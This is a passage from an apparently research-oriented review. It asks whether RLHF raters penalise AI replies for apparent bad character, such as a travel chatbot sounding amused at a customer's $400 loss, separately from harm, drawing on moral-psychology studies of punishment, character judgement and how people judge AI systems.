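# Testing whether people rate AI outputs lower for apparent bad character when the harm is the same

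## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI systems pay people to rate the systems' outputs, and they use the ratings to train the systems further. A rater may mark an output down because it does harm, or because its wording makes the system look callous, gleeful, evasive or defiant, even if blander wording would have done the same harm. The developer sees only the low rating, so separating the two reasons takes an experiment that varies the signs of bad character and keeps the harm fixed. The psychology behind such an experiment comes mostly from research on how people judge and punish other people, and how far it applies to software is an open question.

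Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant, a chatbot on a booking site, whether she needs a visa, and it wrongly tells her that she does not. The airline turns her away, and she misses the flight and loses $400. She writes to complain, the assistant replies, and raters score that reply, say from 1 to 7. Some raters read a neutral version, which admits the mistake and explains how to ask for a refund. Others read a version with the same admission and refund steps, plus a remark that makes the assistant seem amused at her bad luck. The case is useful because the flight has already left when the assistant replies, so the wording cannot change the $400 loss.

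The amused remark is a *character signal*, a feature of an output from which a reader infers a trait of the system that wrote it. The *inferred vice* is the bad trait that the rater attributes to the system, in this case callousness. Using the term does not imply that the system has the vice, or has traits of any kind. *Matched outputs* are versions of one output that differ in the character signal but have the same facts, harm and length.

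### How a rating becomes training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. The model then generates several responses to the same prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference version. In commercial systems, developers repeat this loop many times.

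People can give feedback by scoring a single output or by choosing between outputs. Most developers train on choices, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The most common format shows a rater two responses and a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some projects use an eight-point scale to prevent ties, then keep only which response won. Developers can also turn single scores into choices by pairing the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Lambert notes that the winning response doesn't have to be good, only better than the alternatives shown.

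The reward model gives each response a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard formula. The probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂, given the customer's complaint x, is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring reply, and a gap of two points about 88%. In training, the choices come first and developers fit r to them. If 88 raters in 100 prefer the neutral reply to the amused one, the fitted scores should end up roughly two points apart. The last stage then makes preferred answers more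 probable and unfavoured ones less so, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, covers both the standard method and a variant called Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. Many teams also use AI judges in place of some human raters, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest models.

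None of these versions keeps the rater's reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the method assumes people have preferences about the responses and that the rating task captures them, and they doubt that this always holds. In their analysis of two datasets, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The travel case raises a different worry. Even if every rater were perfectly consistent, a sincere preference for the neutral reply could be about harm or about character, and the data would look the same.

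### Judging the reply and judging the assistant

An *act judgement* is an evaluation of what someone did, and a *person judgement* is an evaluation of who or what did it. "Telling her she needed no visa was a serious mistake" is an act judgement. "This assistant does not care what happens to people" is a person judgement, if we extend the term to cover chatbots. In *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue that people making moral judgements often ask whether someone is good or bad, rather than whether an act is right or wrong, as theorists had assumed. They review experiments in which the two judgements differ, but in those experiments people were judging other people. If a rating form has only one box, a rater who thinks badly of the assistant can record that only in the mark for the reply.

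Raters can also differ in why they mark an output down. A rater with a *retributive motive* does it because the system seems to deserve it, whatever the low mark will achieve. A rater with a *consequence-tracking motive* does it because of the harm the output did or the harm a low mark could prevent. For example, one rater might give the amused reply a 1 because they think a system that laughs at a stranded customer deserves it, while another gives it a 1 because low marks might stop the next version from mocking customers.

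These definitions draw the line in a slightly different place from the research on punishment. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) contrasts just deserts, which looks back at the wrong, with deterrence, which looks ahead to future offences. It counts the size of the harm as part of desert. A juror who fits the sentence to the sum stolen is therefore following desert, whereas a rater who fits the mark to the $400 is tracking consequences under the definitions here. So evidence that people punish by desert does not by itself show that they would mark a chatbot down for its character. The part of desert theory that does carry over is what the paper calls extenuating circumstances. In its example, people punish someone who embezzles to pay for a lavish life more harshly than someone who embezzles the same amount to help the company's exploited workers overseas.

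*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) gives the clearest demonstration that people have a retributive motive. In its laboratory game, players handed money to a trustee, who could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. A punisher could then spend some of his own money to cut the trustee's payoff. The trustee learned of the punishment in the "open" condition but not in the "hidden" one, where the researchers arranged the payoffs so that he could not work it out. Hidden punishment could not teach the trustee anything, yet the 111 men who played the punisher still paid for it, and they spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing. They spent less when a computer had made the same low transfer. They punished more often and more heavily in the open condition, which suggests that they also cared about deterrence.

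The hidden condition answers an objection to earlier studies that Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues raised in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* (2013). Wrongdoers in those studies could expect to find out about the punishment, so people who seemed to want retribution might have been trying to send a message. The retributive interpretation is still disputed. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* tests whether people punish differently when they expect to learn how the punishment affected the wrongdoer. That expectation should make no difference to someone who cares only about giving wrongdoers what they deserve.

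Raters' explanations for their low marks would be hard to trust, so the test needs an experiment that varies the reasons, even though asking raters would be much simpler. When Crockett and colleagues asked men who had punished others in a game about their motives, the men gave retribution an average rating of 1.75 on a five-point scale and deterrence 3.06. Only the deterrence ratings correlated with what the men had done in the game. Carlsmith and colleagues similarly found that participants who said they strongly favoured deterrence then chose sentences based on what offenders deserved.

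### The vice penalty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral reply averages 5.0 and the amused reply 3.5. The *total cue effect* is the whole difference in rating between an output with a character signal and its matched neutral version, so here it is 1.5 points. Anyone with the two averages can compute it. The *vice penalty* is the part of the total cue effect that is due to inferred vice and not to any expected consequence, and no subtraction of those two averages will reveal it. As a rough bookkeeping device:

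total cue effect = vice penalty + effect of expected consequences + everything else

The plus signs are a simplification, because the parts may interact. "Everything else" covers rival explanations unrelated to vice or harm, such as the remark being unprofessional or wasting the reader's time.

Inferred vice also affects the middle term, expected consequences. A rater might think that the assistant is callous, that callous assistants get careless, and that careless assistants strand more customers, and so give the reply a 3. She starts from an inferred vice but lowers the rating because of the danger, so that share of the 1.5 points belongs to expected consequences. The vice penalty is whatever she would still deduct if she were sure that the remark was no guide to what the assistant would do later.

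A vice penalty is a quantity in the ratings, so finding one does not by itself show that any rater had a retributive motive. Raters who wanted to punish the system would produce a vice penalty, but so would raters who simply find callousness ugly and give no thought to what the system deserves.

Points on a seven-point scale mean little to someone who has never used the scale. The *harm equivalent* expresses the effect of a character signal as the amount of extra harm that would lower a rating by the same number of points. If the amused remark lowers the rating by 1.5 points, and raising the customer's loss from $400 to $1,000 lowers the neutral reply's rating by the same amount (invented numbers again), the harm equivalent of the remark is $600. To estimate it, the experimenter has to vary the loss as well as the wording. Raters also have to treat the loss as relevant to the reply. If they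 ignore the loss because they think the reply did not cause the missed flight, no extra loss will lower the rating as much as the remark does, and the harm equivalent does not exist.

### What "the same consequences" can mean

All of this assumes that the consequences are the same across versions, which can mean at least three things. An experimenter can keep them the same in one sense but not in another.

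The *recorded harm* is the harm described in the materials: one wrong answer, one missed flight, and $400. The experimenter writes the materials and can check them line by line. But an amused reply may humiliate the customer who reads it, a harm that the neutral reply does not cause, so the wording has to account for this.

The *perceived harm* is what raters take the harm to be, and it can change even when the recorded harm is the same. Uhlmann and his co-authors describe a study in which people read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. They later remembered the bill as larger if he had done it on purpose than if he had forgotten to pay. In another study they cite, readers were more likely to see a speeding driver as the cause of an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was rushing home to hide a present. A rater who has just read the amused remark might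 likewise remember a bigger loss, or forget that the customer could have checked the visa rules herself. Experimenters can detect such changes with a *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether raters perceived the difference the experimenter intended and no other. Raters of the two versions should differ on how callous the assistant seems but agree on how much the customer lost.

The *expected harm* is what raters think the system will do next, to other customers or to themselves. It is by far the hardest to hold fixed, because people use character to predict behavior. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that signs of integrity matter to us because they suggest that someone will cooperate in future, and signs of missing empathy because they suggest the opposite. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found that people who did not know how a wrongdoer would treat them inferred it from how he had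 treated others, and that this inference predicted whether they punished him. A rater who books her own flights online may likewise take the amused remark as a sign of how the system would treat her.

Survey methodologists have a general name for the difficulty. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show that when an experimenter changes one stated fact, readers revise their beliefs about unstated ones. Tell them that a country is a democracy and they also become readier to place it in Europe. Write Z for the text that the experimenter varies (1 with the signal, 0 without), D for the belief that the experimenter wants to change and B for a reader's background beliefs. Information equivalence requires that, for every reader,

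B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

In the travel case, Z is the amused remark, D is the belief that the assistant is callous, and B includes the belief about how many more customers it will strand. Dafoe and his co-authors simplify their main exposition by assuming that D does not affect B. That assumption looks doubtful for vice. The problem in the democracy experiment is stray associations, but here the association is partly built into the concept, because part of what people mean by "callous" is "likely to hurt others without minding". Even a perfect manipulation, one that directly changed only the belief about callousness, would therefore probably raise expected harm as well.

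Remorse poses the same problem. It softens people's outrage at an offence, but Carlsmith and his co-authors note that it also bears on whether the offender will do it again, so they do not count it among the factors that separate one motive for punishing from another. An apologetic AI reply and an amused one likewise differ both in how much outrage they provoke and in how likely they make a repeat seem.

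Dafoe and colleagues found that spelling out background details evened out readers' beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not their other beliefs. Asking readers to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work. So telling raters that the company has since corrected its visa data addresses their concern about future visa errors, but does little about their suspicion that the assistant will hide the next refund deadline.

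Some evidence suggests that the worry is overdone. In two experiments in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000), participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences but took no account of how likely the offender was to commit similar ones. If raters of AI outputs were as indifferent to the future, a difference in expected harm would hardly affect their ratings. But that is risky to assume, because those participants were sentencing human offenders, whereas the purpose of rating outputs for a developer is to change what the system does later.

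### The nearest published studies

No published experiment on ratings of AI outputs appears to have used this exact design, which varies the character signal, holds the harm fixed, and separates the vice penalty from the expected consequences. This conclusion is based on a limited search, so it is worth searching again before planning such an experiment.

The study closest in method, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to annotate the errors. Assertiveness distorted the annotations, and people preferred the more assertive outputs. Manner can therefore sway a judgement that is supposed to be about substance, although assertiveness is not a vice, and here it worked in the outputs' favour.

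In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, the study closest in subject, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about what counts as bad behaviour by AI and showed them seven mock conversations. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the chatbot ends up suggesting that other people may find the user exhausting. The unkindness is itself the harm, so a low opinion of the chatbot could come from its apparent bad character or from the harm it does. The travel case avoids this confusion by fixing the $400 loss before the reply begins.

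## Evidence that people judge character separately from harm

Everyday judgements of people have the same ambiguity as Banks's interviews, because cruel people usually do more damage than kind ones. Some psychologists have separated judgements of character from judgements of harm by finding cases in which the less harmful act makes the person look worse. Others have kept the act the same and varied how the wrongdoer felt about it. The wrongdoers in all these studies are people or companies.

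### Acts as evidence of character

Most of this work rests on the view that people often judge the person rather than the act, which Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) call a *person-centred account*. On this view, an act matters partly as evidence of character. Someone who watches a man kick a dog learns that the dog is hurt, and also learns something about the man that will remain useful to know. Uhlmann and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that character outlasts the actions it produces.

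How much an act reveals about someone's character has little to do with how much harm it does. According to Uhlmann and his co-authors, bad acts reveal more than good ones, because people often have ulterior motives for being generous, and an act that could have several motives reveals little. They also say that rare or extreme acts reveal a lot, as do decisions that someone makes quickly, makes a personal sacrifice for or accompanies with real emotion. None of these factors depends on the amount of harm, so a trivial act can reveal a lot. *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011) gives the example of John Thain, head of the bank Merrill Lynch, who spent $28,000 of company money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. The curtains drew much more anger than his yearly pay of $83.1 million.

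Judging character helps people predict behaviour, but they may react to bad character without consciously making a prediction. Tannenbaum and colleagues doubt that people consciously work out what an act implies about character, because such inferences tend to be quick and spontaneous. A reaction like that could easily persist when the wrongdoer will never get another chance to do harm. If vice matters only as a forecast of harm, however, the vice penalty should disappear once an experimenter has accounted for expected harm. Few of the experiments below can test whether the penalty persists.

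### The cat and the marble table

Two studies about jealous men give the clearest evidence that people can judge an act differently from the person who did it. In Study 1a, Tannenbaum and colleagues gave 68 undergraduates a story about two men who each learn that their girlfriend has been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. Participants compared the men on a scale from 1 (definitely the man who beat the woman) to 7 (definitely the man who beat the cat), with a midpoint of 4. On average, they rated beating the woman as the more immoral act (3.04), but they judged the man who beat the cat to have the worse character (4.47), based on questions such as which man was more sadistic. Seventy-six percent of participants showed this split.

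Rarity does not seem to explain the split between judgements of the acts and judgements of the men. Participants did think that beating a cat was the less common of the two acts, and unusual acts can reveal more about a person's character. But their views on how common the acts were had no reliable relation to their judgements of either the acts or the men, and the split remained when the researchers controlled for rarity.

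People may reason differently when they see two cases side by side, so Study 1b removed the comparison. Each of 273 adults read about only one of the men and judged either what he had done or what he was like, on scales from 0 to 100. They first read about three other wrongdoers, including a con artist who cheated pensioners, which discouraged them from rating everything at the top of the scale. Higher numbers mean harsher judgments, and *d* is the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

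| | Man who beat his girlfriend | Man who beat the cat | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | 80.0 | 73.0 | 0.35 |
| The man's character | 51.0 | 61.4 | 0.50 |

The harm was unequal in both studies because the researchers wanted a less serious wrong that revealed more about the person's character. This comparison shows that people judge the person separately from the act, but it does not show that a sign of bad character would lower a rating when the harm is the same. One result even suggests the opposite, since the man with the worse character got the better combined score on the questions about the act, which included how much punishment it deserved. The character questions were also mostly about cruelty and normal human feeling, so the finding concerns a lack of empathy more than bad character in general.

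Study 2 comes much closer to matched outputs. Eighty-one adults compared two candidates for chief executive of a manufacturing company. One asked for $2 million a year. The other asked for $1 million a year plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Depending on the version participants read, he wanted the bonus as cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with his own portrait. The cost to the company was the same in all three versions. On the scale below, which runs from −3 to 3, positive numbers favour the cheaper candidate.

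| Bonus | Integrity | Expected conduct as chief executive | Hiring preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Marble table | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.54 |
| Table with portrait | −1.16 | −0.80 | −1.04 |

With the portrait, people preferred the candidate who would cost $960,000 more in the first year alone. That amount is a rough estimate of the harm equivalent to a single vain request, although asking for $2 million presumably reflects on a candidate's character too. The plain table is weaker evidence. The paper describes a reversal there too, but the average for integrity was almost exactly zero, and the hiring average of −0.54, from a group of 31 people, could easily be chance.

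The column on expected conduct matters most for experiments on AI ratings. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked, among other things, which candidate would make sounder business decisions, and ratings on this question fell along with ratings of integrity. People may therefore have objected to the candidate's vanity, or they may have expected someone who wants his face on a table to waste the company's money. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the three measures were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one score. They found that how much the request seemed to reveal about the candidate accounted for 19.5% of the effect on that score. But the score includes expected conduct, so even that share could be partly about consequences.

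This matters a great deal for a finished AI reply, but hardly matters in a hiring decision, where a chief executive's future conduct is the reason for caring about his character. An experimenter would have to measure expected conduct separately, and those answers would have to not be almost perfectly correlated with the answers about vice.

### Glee and indifference

In *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, Gromet, Goodwin and Goodman also kept the harm fixed, but varied how someone felt about it. Some of the people in their stories had caused serious harm and others were only onlookers. Participants judged those who enjoyed the harm immoral and evil, including the onlookers, and wanted to exclude these onlookers socially. An onlooker's private pleasure adds nothing to the victim's loss, so the onlooker stories separate character from harm about as cleanly as a story can. Participants may still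 have been responding to expected harm, because people might reasonably avoid someone who enjoys suffering.

Onlookers were more likely to be judged this way if they enjoyed the harm directly than if their pleasure was indirect. The researchers could separate the effect of pleasure from that of wanting the victim to suffer. Mere indifference could also make someone seem immoral and evil, but the paper reports this for people who had caused the harm. The travel assistant is closer to those people than to the onlookers, because it gave the wrong visa advice.

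The same research also measured support for punishing people who had caused harm, up to the death penalty. *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* (Wheat and Goodwin, 2025) describes a study in which participants read about a murderer who did or did not take pleasure in the killing. They rated how evil he was, how likely he was to reoffend, and how far they supported a court's decision to execute him. Participants supported the execution more when he had enjoyed the killing, and their ratings of evil explained this link beyond their ratings of how likely he was to reoffend.

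This is the nearest thing in these studies to a vice penalty, because it accounts for one of the consequences that people might worry about. A sceptic might still say it is too soon to call it one, since a single question about reoffending may miss other fears, such as violence in prison, and a rough measure of fear doesn't account for all of it.

The crimes are also a very long way from a missed flight.

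*Demons are everywhere* shows how judgments of vice and threat can be hard to separate. Participants punished a stereotypically evil criminal more than another criminal, and the researchers attributed the increase to "demonization", not to retributive feelings. But demonization there meant seeing the criminal as wicked, evil and threatening, so participants may have punished him more because they wanted to be safe.

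It is also hard to keep the harm equal. Uhlmann and colleagues summarise an early report of the work on pleasure, in which a killer showed his enjoyment partly by cutting up the body. Participants judged this killer more harshly but judged the killing equally wrong. Yet cutting up a body is a further act, and the victim's family could fairly call it a further harm. The pattern was similar when the researchers simply told participants that the killer had felt good, so that version is the better model for matched outputs.

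The evidence is less clear for milder wrongs. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) reports four preregistered experiments on revenge, with 2,039 participants after exclusions. In Study 1, 986 Polish students read about someone who was betrayed by their partner, either took revenge or did not, and felt either good or bad afterwards. Participants condemned avengers who felt good more than avengers who felt bad, but this effect was small compared with the effect of taking revenge at all (partial eta squared of 0.015 versus 0.233).

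Study 3, with 213 American adults, did not replicate the result. Visible pleasure in revenge did not reliably change how moral the avenger seemed or how much participants condemned the behaviour, but it did make the avenger seem more competent (5.25 against 4.83 on a seven-point scale). In Study 2, 310 students who imagined colleagues seeing them enjoy a revenge fantasy also expected to look more competent and no less moral.

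Study 4 again used Polish students, 530 of them, but described what the avenger felt rather than what the avenger showed. This time pleasure slightly lowered the avenger's perceived morality, from 2.47 to 2.23, while condemnation of the behaviour was 4.48 either way. The person-centred account predicts this difference between judgments of the person and judgments of the act. The act, and therefore the recorded harm, was the same in both versions, but the researchers did not ask what participants expected the avenger to do next.

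The contrast between Studies 3 and 4 is a problem for research on AI outputs, because a written reply can only show glee, and showing glee did not lower moral ratings in Study 3. The two studies also differed in country and sample size, so the way the feeling was described may not explain the contrast. The gain in perceived competence is a separate problem. If some raters see a gloating reply as more capable, the total effect of the cue could be small even though the same raters think badly of the system's character.

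Callousness can count against someone even when the outcome is good. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a hospital administrator who buys equipment that will save many lives instead of paying for one little boy's operation. Participants praised the decision but thought less of the administrator's character, apparently because he seemed to lack empathy. Wheat and Goodwin report that in their earlier work, when a decision had very good consequences but came from disdain for the people it affected, participants called it evil more often than morally wrong. Changing a wrongdoer's motive from selfishness to disdain also affected judgements of evil more than judgements of wrongness.

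In a well-known story, a company executive launches a product without caring what it does to the environment. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the product harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the product helps. Uhlmann and colleagues argue that people's inferences about his values explain this difference. The two versions change the outcome but not his indifference, so they cannot show how indifference affects people's judgments when the harm is the same.

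### Evasiveness

It is especially hard to keep harm equal when testing evasiveness, because an evasive speaker may be leaving out information about the harm. *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects* (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016) describes three effects that illustrate this problem, all involving companies that are not fully candid with the public.

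In the "presumption of guilt" effect, people judge a company that does not respond to an accusation of misconduct about as harshly as one that an investigation has found guilty. This may be only because they infer from the silence that the company did what it is accused of. In that case, they are reacting to the harm and have no separate dislike of evasion. A rater could make the same kind of inference from an evasive AI reply. If the travel assistant avoids saying whether its visa advice was wrong, the rater may suspect that it has misled other customers too.

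Research on the "moral cliff" effect controls for harm better. One company advertises a skin cream with a model whose skin already looks perfect, and another airbrushes its model to look the same. People see the company that airbrushes as more dishonest, more ill-intentioned and more deserving of punishment, although both advertisements mislead consumers equally. That equality is debatable, since the unretouched picture at least shows skin that somebody has. People may also expect a company that retouches photographs to be dishonest about other things, and therefore to do more harm. Still, both advertisements encourage the same false belief about the cream, and an experiment on evasive wording needs that kind of match.

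The "moral inversion" effect occurs when a company gives money to charity and then spends even more on advertising the gift. People think worse of it than of a company that gives nothing. The charity is better off, so harm cannot explain this judgment, and Tierney and colleagues attribute it to traits such as insincerity. But insincerity is a different fault from evasiveness. None of the three effects involves the cleanest test, in which someone dodges a direct question while the listener learns everything relevant from another source.

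### Defiance

A defiant reply might refuse to apologise, or insist that the system would do the same again. The closest evidence concerns whether wrongdoers regret or embrace what they did, and it includes the revenge experiments, which also bear on glee. In Study 4, observers thought that a colleague who felt bad after taking revenge would feel guiltier and more ashamed the next day than one who felt good. The difference in perceived morality may therefore have arisen because observers credited remorse rather than penalised pleasure. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right, because none of their studies had a neutral version.

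The same gap appears in an experiment, described by the news site PsyPost, in which 302 Americans read about a mall shooting. In some versions the gunman was smiling as if he had got a thrill from it, and in others he seemed distressed by what he had done. The crime is the same, but a comparison of the two combines the effect of the smile with the effect of the distress. It would be an equivalent mistake to compare a defiant AI reply with an apologetic one and attribute the whole difference to defiance.

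Two other findings in the review by Uhlmann and colleagues bear more closely on defiance, which is an attitude to one's own act. In one study, hijackers forced an airline passenger to kill another hostage. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to kill the man anyway, even though the death and the coercion were the same. In the other, people blamed someone less for violence committed in an uncontrollable rage, because they assumed that he did not really want to have such impulses. Both findings suggest that people blame a wrongdoer more when he seems to endorse what he did, as a defiant wrongdoer does. People probably also infer from defiance that he would do it again, so these studies do not rule out expected harm as a reason for the greater blame.

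### Whether character changes the verdict on the act

Raters usually score a reply, so their task looks like judging an act. If people always kept judgements of acts separate from judgements of character, a rater could think the travel assistant callous and still give its reply a fair mark. Some of the results above are consistent with this separation. In Study 4, participants condemned the revenge equally whether or not the avenger enjoyed it, and in the early report, the killer's pleasure did not make the killing seem more wrong.

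Other results suggest that the two judgements influence each other. In a study described by Uhlmann and colleagues, participants judged the defacing of a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. more harshly if they had first thought about the moral character of the person who did it. The cases of the driver hiding cocaine and the diner who skipped the bill, from the same review, show that a bad motive can change what people believe about causes and costs. The two judgements also sometimes agree, as when participants gave largely identical verdicts on the short selling of stocks and on the people who did it.

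Character appears to weigh more in people's decisions about how to treat someone than in their judgments of how wrong an act was. In another study in the review, participants thought that punching a co-worker was more immoral than muttering a racial slur about him that nobody heard, but they judged the man who muttered the slur to have worse character and were less willing to be his friend. The hiring preferences in the marble-table study and the social exclusion of gleeful onlookers were also decisions about how to treat someone.

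Wheat and Goodwin gave 238 students short descriptions of crimes, from accidentally taking someone's umbrella to malicious murder, and tested whether judgements of the act or of the offender better predicted views on punishment. Judgements of the offender better predicted support for the death penalty and beliefs about whether the offender could reform. Neither kind of judgement better predicted the general severity of punishment. Because the harm varied enormously between crimes and the results are correlations, they cannot show how character affects judgements when the harm is equal. They do suggest that character matters most when people decide whether someone is beyond reform, which is not what a rater decides about a single AI reply.

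It is unclear which of these a rating resembles. The instructions may ask only about the reply, but raters who know developers use the scores for training may feel they are deciding what should happen to the system. An experiment could therefore find that raters penalize apparent bad character under one set of instructions but not under another.

### How well the findings replicate

Many of the original studies were small, which makes independent replications especially valuable. Tierney and colleagues describe a project in which 25 research groups tested ten effects from a single laboratory before the effects were published. The data covered 11,805 people, including the original participants. Six effects met every criterion for replication, including statistical significance and the same direction as the original. One replicated at a smaller size, one replicated in the United States but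 not elsewhere, and two failed entirely.

The ten effects included the three about companies and the "bigot-misanthrope" effect, which is central to the person-centred account. To test the bigot-misanthrope effect, participants compared a manager who mistreated only his Black employees with one who mistreated everyone. The bigot harmed far fewer people, but participants found his behaviour more informative about his character. The original study had 46 participants, and the replications had 3,040. The project's full empirical report gives the result for each effect and is worth checking before relying on silence, airbrushing or advertised charity as a precedent.

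The studies of the cat and the marble table were not among the ten, so the project provides only indirect evidence about them. The test also favored the original findings in one respect, because the original researchers chose the replicating laboratories for their expertise and for their access to people who should show the effect. This choice rules out some common explanations for a failed replication, which makes the two complete failures harder to dismiss. It also means that the six successes may not extend to every population.

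Tannenbaum and colleagues drew most of their participants from the United States and other Western countries. They note that East Asians are more likely to consider a person's situation when explaining behaviour, but suspect that this difference is smaller for judgments of moral character. They cite preliminary evidence that Americans and Indians drew equally negative conclusions about a chief executive with frivolous perks. An experiment with raters from only one country could not test this.

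## Evidence that people react to the apparent character of AI

Whether people hold bad character against an AI system as they do against a person depends partly on what they think the system is. The person-centred account suggests that people judge character mainly to predict behaviour. If so, they have a reason to judge a chatbot's character too, because they may have to rely on it later. But callousness and glee involve feelings, and many people doubt that software feels anything. Those people could blame the amused remark to the stranded customer on bad programming and think no worse of the assistant.

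Companies have no feelings either, yet people readily call them dishonest and ill-intentioned. But participants may be thinking of the people in those companies. Chatbots also have people behind them, and some of the evidence suggests that those people get much of the blame.

The age of this evidence matters because some of the studies date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few participants in those studies would have talked to a capable chatbot, and they were judging imaginary robots and programs, perhaps with films in mind.

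### Vice without feelings

The most direct test is *Artificial virtue* (Gamez, Shank and colleagues, 2020), which described humans or AI agents behaving virtuously or viciously in situations that involved truth, justice, fear, wealth or honour. Participants rated how virtuous or vicious the agent was. They ascribed both virtue and vice to AI, but less strongly than to humans, and their explanations were more varied and complex. Other things being equal, the penalty for apparent vice should therefore be smaller for an AI system than for a person who writes the same words.

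The experiment asked people directly about virtue and vice, whereas someone rating a chatbot's reply would have to think of the assistant's character unprompted. The vicious agents also behaved worse than the virtuous ones, so comparing the two does not hold harm fixed and is less informative than comparing humans with AI.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) found a similar pattern after chatbots had become common. In its first study, 720 American adults read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its co-workers' work and got many of them scolded. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant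 was to do bad things, such as breaking the law.

| | Neutral act | Immoral act | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

The paper's text describes the rise as larger for the individual chatbot than for the individual human, but its averages show the reverse, with the chatbot's misconduct damaging its reputation about three-quarters as much as the human's. But these ratings are predictions of conduct, so they measure expected harm at least as much as vice. The immoral assistant, unlike the neutral one, had also done real damage.

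The last two rows show that the damage spread to other assistants. The difference between chatbots and humans was not statistically significant there, but it was clearer in a second study with 684 participants. In that study, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are.

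This spillover makes expected harm harder to control. An experimenter might tell raters that the company has already shut down the travel assistant, so it can't strand anyone else. But a rater who takes the amused remark as a sign of what AI systems are like would still have reason to worry about other systems. She might also mark down the next reply she reads, even if she knows a different system wrote it.

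People strongly doubt that machines have feelings, at least when given only a short description of them. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 American adults rated a selection of 26 entities, 14 of them AIs, on scales from 0 to 100. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They gave AIs higher scores for moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The highest-scoring AI, a self-driving Tesla, scored level with a chimpanzee.

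So people can hold a system responsible without thinking it feels anything. This should matter for apparent glee, because someone who thinks ChatGPT feels no more than a rock has no reason to believe it enjoyed a customer missing a flight. But the participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity. Ladak and colleagues cite other research in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and feeling after reading its answers to three short prompts. Raters of AI outputs read many replies, and a vividly gloating one might have the same effect.

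### Blame, knowledge and harm

Two studies of blame fit poorly with the claim, roughly the one Hidalgo and colleagues are known for, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that claim were right, signs of bad character would have little effect on how people rate machines.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 American adults each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and he either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

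Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgements far more than the outcome did. For blame, partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor explains, was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.002 for the outcome. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no reliable difference to how wrong the action seemed, and only a small difference to blame. Participants ascribed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the others. They could have said that it merely "had information" about the pollution, but they did not favour that wording for the robot.

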